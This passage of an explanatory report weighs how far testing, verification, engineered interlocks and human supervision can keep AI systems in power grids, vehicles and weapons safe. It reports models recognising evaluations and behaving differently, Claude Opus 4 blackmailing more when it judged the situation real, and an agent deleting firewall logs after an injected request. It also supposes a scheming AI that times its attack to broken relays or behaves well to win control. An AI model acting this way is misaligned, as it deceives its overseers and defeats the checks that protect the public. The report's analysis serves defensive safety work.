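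Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would already be in public use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that measuring safety accurately may be impossible until very many of the cars are on the road.

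That is roughly what has happened. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company's published rates imply the following totals.

| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
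| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Deaths, at the 2013 US average | About 3 | No separate figure |

The injury result is strong because 180 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human average. At least one crash has been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but these statistics count crashes regardless of fault, and one death raises the limit to about 1.7.

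The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, checked an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The researchers had to clean the federal data by hand, removing hundreds of duplicates and judging which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage.

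The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. It leaves out freeways, so the excellent record did not reveal the trouble that led to California's freeway ban.

An average is also weak evidence about failures that affect every car at once. Cars can crash on any mile, but a bad update can disable the whole fleet only when an update is released, so the relevant sample is the number of updates. If a company has released 50 without such a failure, it can claim only that the risk is below 6% per update, with 95% confidence by the rule of three, however far the cars have driven. The same arithmetic applies to a utility's AI agents in a regional blackout. These rare, system-wide failures matter far more to a Skynet scenario than ordinary crashes do.

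### New software and prior evidence

The rule of three assumes a system that stays the same, but Waymo changed its software many times during those miles. Its statistics pool all the versions because, Waymo explains, splitting the miles would leave too few to analyse. In the spring of 2026 the fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month. If a monthly update reset the count to zero, even a month without deaths could not rule out a death rate of up to about 16 times the human average.

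A complete reset would be too harsh, since most of a program usually survives an update. The near-identical results for the earlier and later miles also suggest that updates haven't made ordinary driving worse. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction three months and about 50 million miles earlier. But a new fault can go unnoticed while the average stays steady. "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," the safety researcher Phil Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026). The article reported that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta kept passing school buses while children were getting off.

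*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test evidence must come from the same version of the software. It says data from older versions is probably unusable for machine-learning parts, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what has carried over.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, look for a middle course using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with how confident the tester was beforehand. Let θ be the tester's confidence, before any road tests, that the car meets a demanding goal g, set at 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief, which is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the human rate p. Such a car is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The number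 of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver is

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − g)

where the 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

| What the tester knows | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Only the road record (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident beforehand | 476 million |
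| New version after those 69 million miles, 99% confident it is no worse | 19 million more |
| The same, but 80% confident it is no worse | 170 million more |

In the last row, the new version needs more testing than the original did because the original had strong engineering evidence behind it, while the new version has only a weaker claim that it resembles the original. A 20% doubt about an update can therefore require more testing than a new design that starts with good evidence.

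This method requires far less driving, but it also requires a justification for θ. For a car, much of that justification can come from a simple subsystem that stops it safely and that engineers can check by conventional means. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on both the 1993 and 2020 papers, wrote in the exchange with Jones that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". Nobody has comparable grounds for 90% confidence that a general-purpose agent will accept every order to stop, so its developers would have to rely much more on its record of safe operation.

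### Simulation, hardware trials and staged release

Simulation is the cheapest way to add miles to a safety record. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones, according to Zhao and colleagues. Simulated miles are weaker evidence than real ones, because a simulated pedestrian does only what a programmer or a model of past pedestrians allows. If they were equally good evidence, 10 billion miles without a death would show a death rate 36 times lower than that of human drivers.

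Testers can make simulation more efficient by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose another car cuts across a driverless car's path once in a million miles. If the software avoids a crash in all 3,000 simulated versions of this event, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 events, or one crash of this type per billion miles. Ordinary driving would take 3 billion miles to show the same thing. This method works only if the tester knows how often such events occur and has thought of all the important ones. Waymo used a version of it to study fatal crashes near Phoenix. In the simulations, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

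Hardware-in-the-loop trials connect real equipment to a simulation, as Sandia's researchers did with their grid controller. These trials can reveal signal delays and sensor noise that a pure simulation leaves out. But the equipment runs in real time, so the trials can't produce billions of cases.

Staged deployment spreads the remaining risk over time. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a tester starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for n hours without failing, the chance of a failure in the next m hours is

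m / (n + m)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the risk of a failure is 9% over the next 100 hours and 50% over the next 1,000. A company could therefore begin with one substation and expand only as the failure-free record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more developed version of this approach, in which cautious predictions limit each stage of a driverless car's release.

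Evidence loses value when conditions change between stages. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely all winter and now faces summer. Even though the tester in the example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

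Staged deployment is less reliable against a system whose goal conflicts with its operators'. A faulty controller fails when it meets the conditions that trigger the fault, whether it controls one substation or a hundred. An agent that plans could behave well at one substation because it expects this to earn it control of the other 99.

### What a proof about a neural network proves

Formal verification is meant to avoid statistics altogether. A program proves mathematically that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range, rather than testing only some of them.

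The classic demonstration involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a tool called Reluplex to check the networks. They proved that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. When they checked a different rule, the tool found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. Some proofs took hours or days, even for networks this small.

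Verification tools have since handled image-recognition networks with over 100 million parameters, but they prove a much weaker property, which is that tiny changes to one picture won't change the label the network gives it. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the next photograph. As networks have grown, the properties that tools can prove about them have generally become narrower.

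Such a proof could be useful for a narrow grid controller. A utility could in principle prove that, for any voltage readings within the normal range, the controller never chooses a transformer setting that would damage equipment. But if the rule concerns only the controller's output, engineers can get the same guarantee more easily by adding a few lines of ordinary code that block forbidden settings.

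Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. The first is that a proof can contain mistakes, which is a much smaller problem now that computers check proofs line by line. The second is that a proof describes a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, and checking the proof cannot show that the model matches the world. For example, a controller that gets its data from a sensor stuck on one reading can obey every rule that engineers proved it would obey and still black out a city.

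For language-model agents, stating the rule to be proved is a harder problem than the size of the model. Katz and colleagues could write their rule as a set of inequalities between numbers, but nobody knows how to write "do not act against the operators" that way, because the inputs are emails, alarms and web pages, and whether an action harms the operators depends on what happens afterwards.

### Rare conditions and deliberate attacks

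Imagine that a controller always fails when two particular power lines are out during a heatwave, a combination that occurs in one hour out of 10,000. A tester who runs it for 3,000 ordinary hours has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If there are none, the tester can correctly claim that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours. If the combination occurs in one hour out of 20 the following summer, the controller will fail 500 times as often, even though neither it nor the test was defective. The tester's claim was true only for the conditions during the test.

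Engineers can test a bridge by loading it far beyond its normal traffic. If it stands, they can trust it under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software because software tends to fail on specific combinations of events rather than beyond some level of stress. A controller may handle the worst storm in the test set and fail in a mild one with an unusual sequence of alarms.

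An attacker makes this problem worse by searching for these combinations. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The attacking program played poorly by normal standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo had played millions of games in training without correcting the flaw, because sensible opponents didn't create such positions.

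Random testing is very unlikely to find a hidden trigger, such as one an attacker planted by tampering with training data. Ten letters can form about 140 trillion sequences. If the trigger were one of them, a company that sent an agent a billion random sequences would have less than one chance in 100,000 of hitting it, while the attacker, who knows the trigger, needs only one message. Companies therefore hire people to attack their systems, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't find a way in with the time and tools they had.

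### Models that recognise a test

Many language models, unlike valves, can to some degree distinguish a test from real use, and this evaluation awareness may change how they behave. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the term comes from Joe Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) later tested 12 models, and the four open ones scored between 0.78 and 0.81. On some sets of tests, three leading closed models gave an average probability above 83% that they were looking at a test.

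What a model can recognise when asked may differ greatly from what it mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AISI on two successive Anthropic models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned during the test that it might be one | 11.0% | 2.3% |

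A developer who looked only for spontaneous remarks would have thought that awareness had dropped by four-fifths, even though the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled. Developers' published safety reports usually rely on such remarks. For example, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. By itself, that figure is weak evidence of how often the model knew it was being tested. Asking a model whether it was in a test may give it the idea, which could inflate the higher figures.

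Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on their answers.

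Training may also make models better at recognising tests. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, the covert behaviour fell but the models' awareness of their situation rose. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore argues that part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator, possibly also Apollo Research, declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often described the situation as a test.

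If recognition were random, testers could correct for it. Suppose a model always behaves well in the fraction r of tests that it recognises. Only the rest provide information, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to

3 / (n × (1 − r))

With r at 45.5%, this is 5.5/n, and less than twice as many tests would make up for the loss. But recognition probably isn't random. A fake control room that offers a convenient chance to lock out the engineers looks much more like a test than a request to summarise a maintenance log. If a model recognises every test of the dangerous kind, r equals 1 for those tests, and running more of them won't help.

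One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. A utility could run an agent in "shadow mode", giving it live data from the grid without carrying out its commands. This would look real at first, but an agent that ordered a breaker to open and saw no change in the current could work out that its commands had no effect. To hide this, the utility would have to simulate the grid's response convincingly. The last resort is to monitor the agent closely in real use, where there is no test to detect but its mistakes could affect the grid.

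### Testing autonomous weapons

Military testers face all of these problems with fewer trials and an enemy who adapts. US law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to see whether typical military users can rely on a weapon. For an autonomous weapon, realistic conditions include ordinary crews, jamming, decoys, bad weather, and civilians and friendly forces near the target. Tests run by the manufacturer's engineers, rather than ordinary crews, would probably have missed the misunderstanding that led a Patriot crew to shoot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

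To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle fewer than once in 1,000 times, testers would need 3,000 attacks without an error. If each drone cost $50,000, they would use up $150 million worth of drones to test one version of the software in one kind of terrain. Testers can spend less by flying the sensors over a range without firing, or by simulating attacks, but these tests include only the enemy tricks that someone has imagined. Drones in a swarm can also interfere with each other, and the number of pairs that could do so grows from three in a swarm of three drones to 44,850 in a swarm of 300.

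The record must also separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that, for driverless cars, even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when the two are logged together as failures. A system with few failures in total could still have a high rate of either error. In air defence, a false alarm may mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, and a missed danger means letting a missile through.

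Armed forces sometimes have reason to accept more risk. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection against the enemy calls for advanced technology, even though simple, conservative designs protect better against the system's own faults. Some of the testing then happens in combat. Ukrainian drone makers get realistic results within days, but when a drone attacks the wrong target, much of the evidence is destroyed with it.

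The United States reduced its capacity for independent checks as it bought more autonomy. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the armed services' trials and report the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said this would remove duplicated work, get weapons to troops faster and save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own trials, but they also want the weapons they have ordered, and the office was valuable because it had no such interest. With half the staff, it can examine fewer test plans closely, while software updates create more versions to examine.

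### Which links testing weakens

Testing does most to reduce the chance that safeguards fail, provided the safeguards are simple and separate from the AI. A utility can show that a cut-off switch fails less than once in 1,000 times by operating it 3,000 times, which takes 50 hours at one test a minute. The switch can't detect that it is being tested, and it works the same whatever goal the AI has, as long as the AI can't alter it. Testing is far less useful for a safeguard that depends on the AI's cooperation, such as an instruction to stop when told.

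Tests do much less to rule out an opposed goal. Suppose a developer thinks there's a 10% chance that a model has one. A test catches 90% of such models if they don't recognise it, and harmless models always pass. If no model recognises the test, a pass cuts the chance to about 1%. If models with an opposed goal recognise it four times out of five and then behave well, the chance falls only to about 8%. A failure would be much more informative than a pass, because it would give the developer a specific fault to investigate and a reason to hold the model back.

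Tests of recovery stop short of the most severe cases, because a company can't black out a city for practice.

Of the steps in a Skynet scenario, an AI system gaining access is the one that testing does least to make unlikely. Attack exercises can find ways for a hacker to get in, but people deliberately granted most of the access that AI systems have today, usually because good test results persuaded them. Testing can therefore make a system safer to connect and also make people more likely to connect it, even when the results are good only because the model detected the test.

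## Engineered limits and human supervision

Engineers who run dangerous plants test their controllers, but they also assume a controller will sometimes give a bad command, so they surround it with devices that block the command or limit the damage. Most of these devices are older than modern AI, and they work the same way whether the command comes from a bug, a hacker or an AI with a goal of its own. People who approve or veto an AI's actions add further protection, but experiments suggest it is much weaker.

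### One bad command to a power station

Suppose an AI dispatcher that starts and stops a city's power stations orders a gas turbine's generator to connect to the grid at the wrong moment. The voltage on each side of the breaker rises and falls 50 times a second, and the two sides must be in step when the breaker closes. If they are a third of a cycle apart, the grid wrenches the generator into line with enough force to damage its shaft. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator within minutes by repeatedly closing its breaker out of step.

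The dispatcher's command first reaches a gateway between the business network and the control network. The gateway passes on only the types of command on its list. If the list includes output targets but not breaker commands, the gateway blocks this command. But the company may have added breaker commands so that the dispatcher could start power stations faster.

A run-time assurance monitor then checks the command. This simple program, which engineers have verified, takes over from the dispatcher when a command would break a safety limit. Here it would leave the breaker open. It could miss the danger if its readings came from the same faulty data feed as the dispatcher's.

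At the power station, a relay measures the voltage on both sides of the breaker through its own wiring. It keeps the closing circuit disconnected until the two voltages are within about 10 degrees of each other in their 360-degree cycle. The relay takes no information from the dispatcher, so the dispatcher can't give it false readings.

If the relay is faulty and the breaker closes, other protective relays detect the surge and open it again, typically in about a tenth of a second. This is too late to prevent the first jolt, but it stops the current from burning out the generator. The turbine then has nothing to drive, so it speeds up until, at around 110% of normal speed, a safety instrumented system shuts off the fuel. Some older turbines do this with a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft, which flies outwards at that speed and knocks a lever.

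Repair staff disconnect the generator and connect it to earth to prevent electric shocks. While the earth connection is in place, a mechanical interlock, such as a metal bar or a trapped key, prevents the breaker from closing, even if the dispatcher repeatedly commands it to close.

### A simple controller that takes over

Run-time assurance is the newest of these layers and the one most directly designed for controllers that engineers can't fully verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the approach in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. The monitor has to calculate the latest point at which it can take over from the controller.

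Suppose an AI fills a water tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. The level can rise by at most 4 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks it every 30 seconds, and the backup controller needs two minutes to close the inlet valve. In the worst case, the level keeps rising for two and a half minutes after the last acceptable reading:

4 × (0.5 + 2) = 10 centimetres

The monitor therefore has to step in at 90 centimetres. The tank will then never overflow, whatever the AI does, as long as the sensor and valve work and the AI can't alter the monitor. But the company can't use the top tenth of its tank.

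The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller that sometimes fails. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

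The method needs a safe action that a simple controller can always take. For a tank, the controller can close a valve, but a power grid in a heatwave may have no equivalent safe action. Disconnecting one line overloads others, and disconnecting customers harms them. During the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected to protect themselves made the collapse worse.

### How often the layers fail

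The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety systems by how often they may fail when needed. A system at the lowest of the four levels must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a system at the highest level must fail less than once in 10,000 times. Factories and refineries rarely use systems above the third level.

Safety equipment can sit broken for months without anyone noticing, because it has nothing to do on a normal day. The chance that it will fail when needed therefore depends on how often staff test it:

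chance of failure ≈ failure rate × (time between tests ÷ 2)

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the time between tests. A relay that breaks once in 100 years and is tested yearly has a 0.5% chance of being broken when needed. Testing it only every five years raises the chance to 2.5%.

Engineers estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the rate of damaging commands by the failure rate of each safeguard. If the dispatcher gives one damaging command a year, the monitor misses one in ten and the relay fails one time in 200, the generator will suffer damage about once in 2,000 years. This estimate holds only if the safeguards fail independently.

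Real equipment doesn't always meet its targets. NERC's annual reviews in recent years have found that roughly 6–8% of grid protection operations in North America were errors. In most cases, the equipment disconnected something it should have left alone, which is usually less dangerous than failing to act. In December 2005, both defences against overfilling a tank failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The gauge stuck, as it had many times before, and a separate high-level switch didn't work because staff hadn't fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The explosion injured 43 people.

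These failure rates also indicate the risk only if the danger arrives at a random moment. An AI system that planned against its operators and could read maintenance records might wait until a relay was out of service. If 200 power stations each have one relay with a 0.5% chance of being broken, an average of one relay is broken at any given time. Relays that protect a single site well against accidents may therefore give much less protection against an opponent that can search many sites for the weakest.

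### Settings that someone can change from a distance

Separation is strongest when engineers must visit a safety device to change it. Companies have steadily given this up, because an engineer at a desk can adjust hundreds of relays in the time it takes to drive to one. Anyone who breaks into the company's network could then use the same connection to reach the relays.

In 2017 attackers used such a route to target the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware known as Triton. The system's controllers had a physical key that staff could turn to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers rewrote part of the controllers' memory over the network, but made a mistake that triggered a safe shutdown and led to their discovery. The safety system survived partly by luck, and would have been better protected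 if staff had turned the key to block reprogramming.

A year earlier, the hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv had also tried to disable protective relays at a substation, but an error in their code stopped them. The two cases show that skilled attackers already target safety systems.

One-way data flow removes the route altogether. A data diode has a light source on the plant's side and a light sensor on the other, with no equipment to send anything back, so the plant can export its readings but no message can enter through the diode. CISA recommends one-way transfer when data from a plant must reach a business network. It also warns that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a buyer could weaken the separation just by replacing an old controller.

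A diode works with an AI that only gives advice, but a company that lets the dispatcher send commands has to open a path in the other direction. The gateway can restrict what travels along that path, but without the diode's physical guarantee. Even complete separation can fail, because people carry files and equipment into plants. The Stuxnet worm probably reached the isolated systems controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges on USB drives. It then damaged many of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

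### Commands that break no rule

Most protective devices are designed on the assumption that disconnecting equipment is safe. They will stop an AI from wrecking a generator, but not from switching it off. An AI could try to black out a city by ordering breakers to open, which they are built to do at any time. Hackers did this in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, using the operators' own control screens.

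The layers are therefore much better at preventing destruction than interruption. This affects how long a blackout lasts, because crews can close an open breaker in minutes once they control it, while a utility may wait a year or more for a new large transformer. GovAI's week-long national blackout would require either lasting damage, which relays make difficult, or repeated interference with the recovery.

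Manual fallback limits the length of an interruption. In 2015 the Ukrainian utilities restored power within six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This was possible because the breakers had local handles and people knew how to use them. CISA asks operators to make every AI-enabled process revert to conventional automation or manual control when its performance crosses thresholds they have set.

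A manual control is useful only if people can operate it in the conditions where they need it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The crew of the second aircraft switched off the motor the software was driving, but then couldn't turn the manual wheel because the air pressed too hard on the tail at that speed.

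### People who trust the machine

A person who must approve each action could in principle catch harmful commands that break no rule, such as an order to cut off a hospital's district. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, makes the person less likely to catch them.

In a classic experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. On six occasions the aid failed to point out an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it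 about 65% of the time.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

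| Layer | How often it fails when needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system, third level | Less than 1 in 1,000 | Design target |
| Safety system, first level | Less than 1 in 10 | Design target |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 1 in 10 at best | Engineers' usual assumption |
| Student whose aid missed an event | 4 in 10 | 1999 experiment |
| Most experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | More than 5 in 10 | 2023 experiment |

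The experimental rates don't transfer directly to a control room, because the students weren't trained operators and grading a mammogram takes judgement, which radiologists can get wrong even without AI. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is so large that human approval would still be a weak layer of protection if operators did several times better.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in later work that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as individuals, but that making people accountable for accuracy reduced them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that resembled military identification. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Over-reliance on the AI was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew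 more. Training probably helps, although the participants were members of the public, not air-defence crews.

An effective supervisor also needs manual skill, which automation gives them fewer chances to practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A grid operator would need these skills after taking over from an AI.

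A 2025 Polish study found a similar effect among specialists who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the technology to 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study compared the periods before and after the introduction instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a heavier workload or a change in patients may explain some of the drop. CISA tells infrastructure operators to expect the same problem and to train staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

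### Seconds, minutes and hours

Human approval also takes time, and the time available varies enormously. In the 2003 Northeast blackout, people had an hour between the first major line failure and the final cascade. The Iberian grid collapsed in 24 seconds. A relay has to remove a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. Requiring a person to approve every action would be sensible in the first case, nearly useless in the second and dangerous in the third.

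Air defence allows even less time for life-and-death decisions. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 27 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, or 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* distinguishes a human "in the loop", which roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, from a human "on the loop", who supervises. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and the weapon starts firing after 10, the supervisor can stop only the later shots.

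More human control doesn't always produce better decisions. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under attack from gunboats reported that it was descending towards them. The crew acted against correct computer data, whereas the Patriot shootdowns 15 years later involved too much trust in the machine.

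### Law and advice

Most published rules about AI in infrastructure are only advice. CISA's December 2025 guidance, published jointly by nine agencies, warns against using language models in safety decisions and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The guidance also notes that AI systems may not meet existing safety certifications and that international AI standards mostly address office computing rather than industrial plants.

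In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require restarts. In another, an agent with permission to install software across a company also deletes the firewall's logs because someone slipped that request into an instruction.

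Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance, dated 1 May 2026, calls for human approval of high-risk actions and puts reversibility ahead of efficiency. An AI dispatcher with authority over breakers would clearly go against it. But the agencies wrote the guidance for information technology, and they acknowledge in its introduction that AI agents already increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

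The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand, override and stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

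The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the later date covers critical infrastructure and says the official reason is to allow time for standards and support measures. The delay also gives companies 16 more months to install systems before the duties begin. The Act's scope is another weakness. An AI that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main is plainly a safety component, but a company might argue that an AI dispatcher that only reduces costs is not. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

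NERC already enforces binding security standards that require American grid operators to keep a controlled boundary around important control systems, whether or not AI is involved. In 2019 it proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a utility that news reports identified as Duke Energy. The case shows that regulators check compliance, but also that a large company can break the rules many times. Compliance is worse in the water industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic legal requirements on risk and emergency planning, and some still used default passwords.

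If companies often miss binding requirements, they probably miss voluntary ones more often, though hardly anyone has measured this for AI. Crowell cites the research firm Gartner's finding that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their AI agents. This figure measures confidence rather than compliance, and it covers companies of all kinds, few of which run power grids.

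### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. As an internal policy, it binds the armed forces, but the department can rewrite it without Congress. Breaking Defense quotes a comment made when the directive was released that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

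The Department of Defense's directive, the best-known American rule on autonomy, also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It would therefore not cover the military hacking agents that Dubber and Lazar fear, even if those agents could cut off a country's electricity.

President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

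Another of its provisions forbids any arrangement that would let a company disable an AI system the military depends on. This makes sense in wartime, when a supplier or someone with a stolen password could otherwise switch off a weapon. But it also removes one way for outsiders to shut down a system that has gone wrong, so the military has to provide its own means of doing so.

Critics think the order loosens restrictions on AI. The privacy group EPIC expressed this view in its headline, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such incidents to turn host countries against American bases.

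Congress has considered turning parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe way to switch to manual control and records of how a system chose its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would begin to fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. It never spells out what human judgement would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target might satisfy it.

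### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have had strict engineered limits for decades. Since 1968 American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Coded locks prevent anyone from arming most of these weapons without authorisation. Earlier weapons were less safe. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, several of the safety devices on one hydrogen bomb failed or operated as if someone had meant to drop it, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

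These devices would hinder an AI that tried to fire a weapon without valid codes. They would not help if a government gave an AI the codes, or if leaders ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported that an attack was under way.

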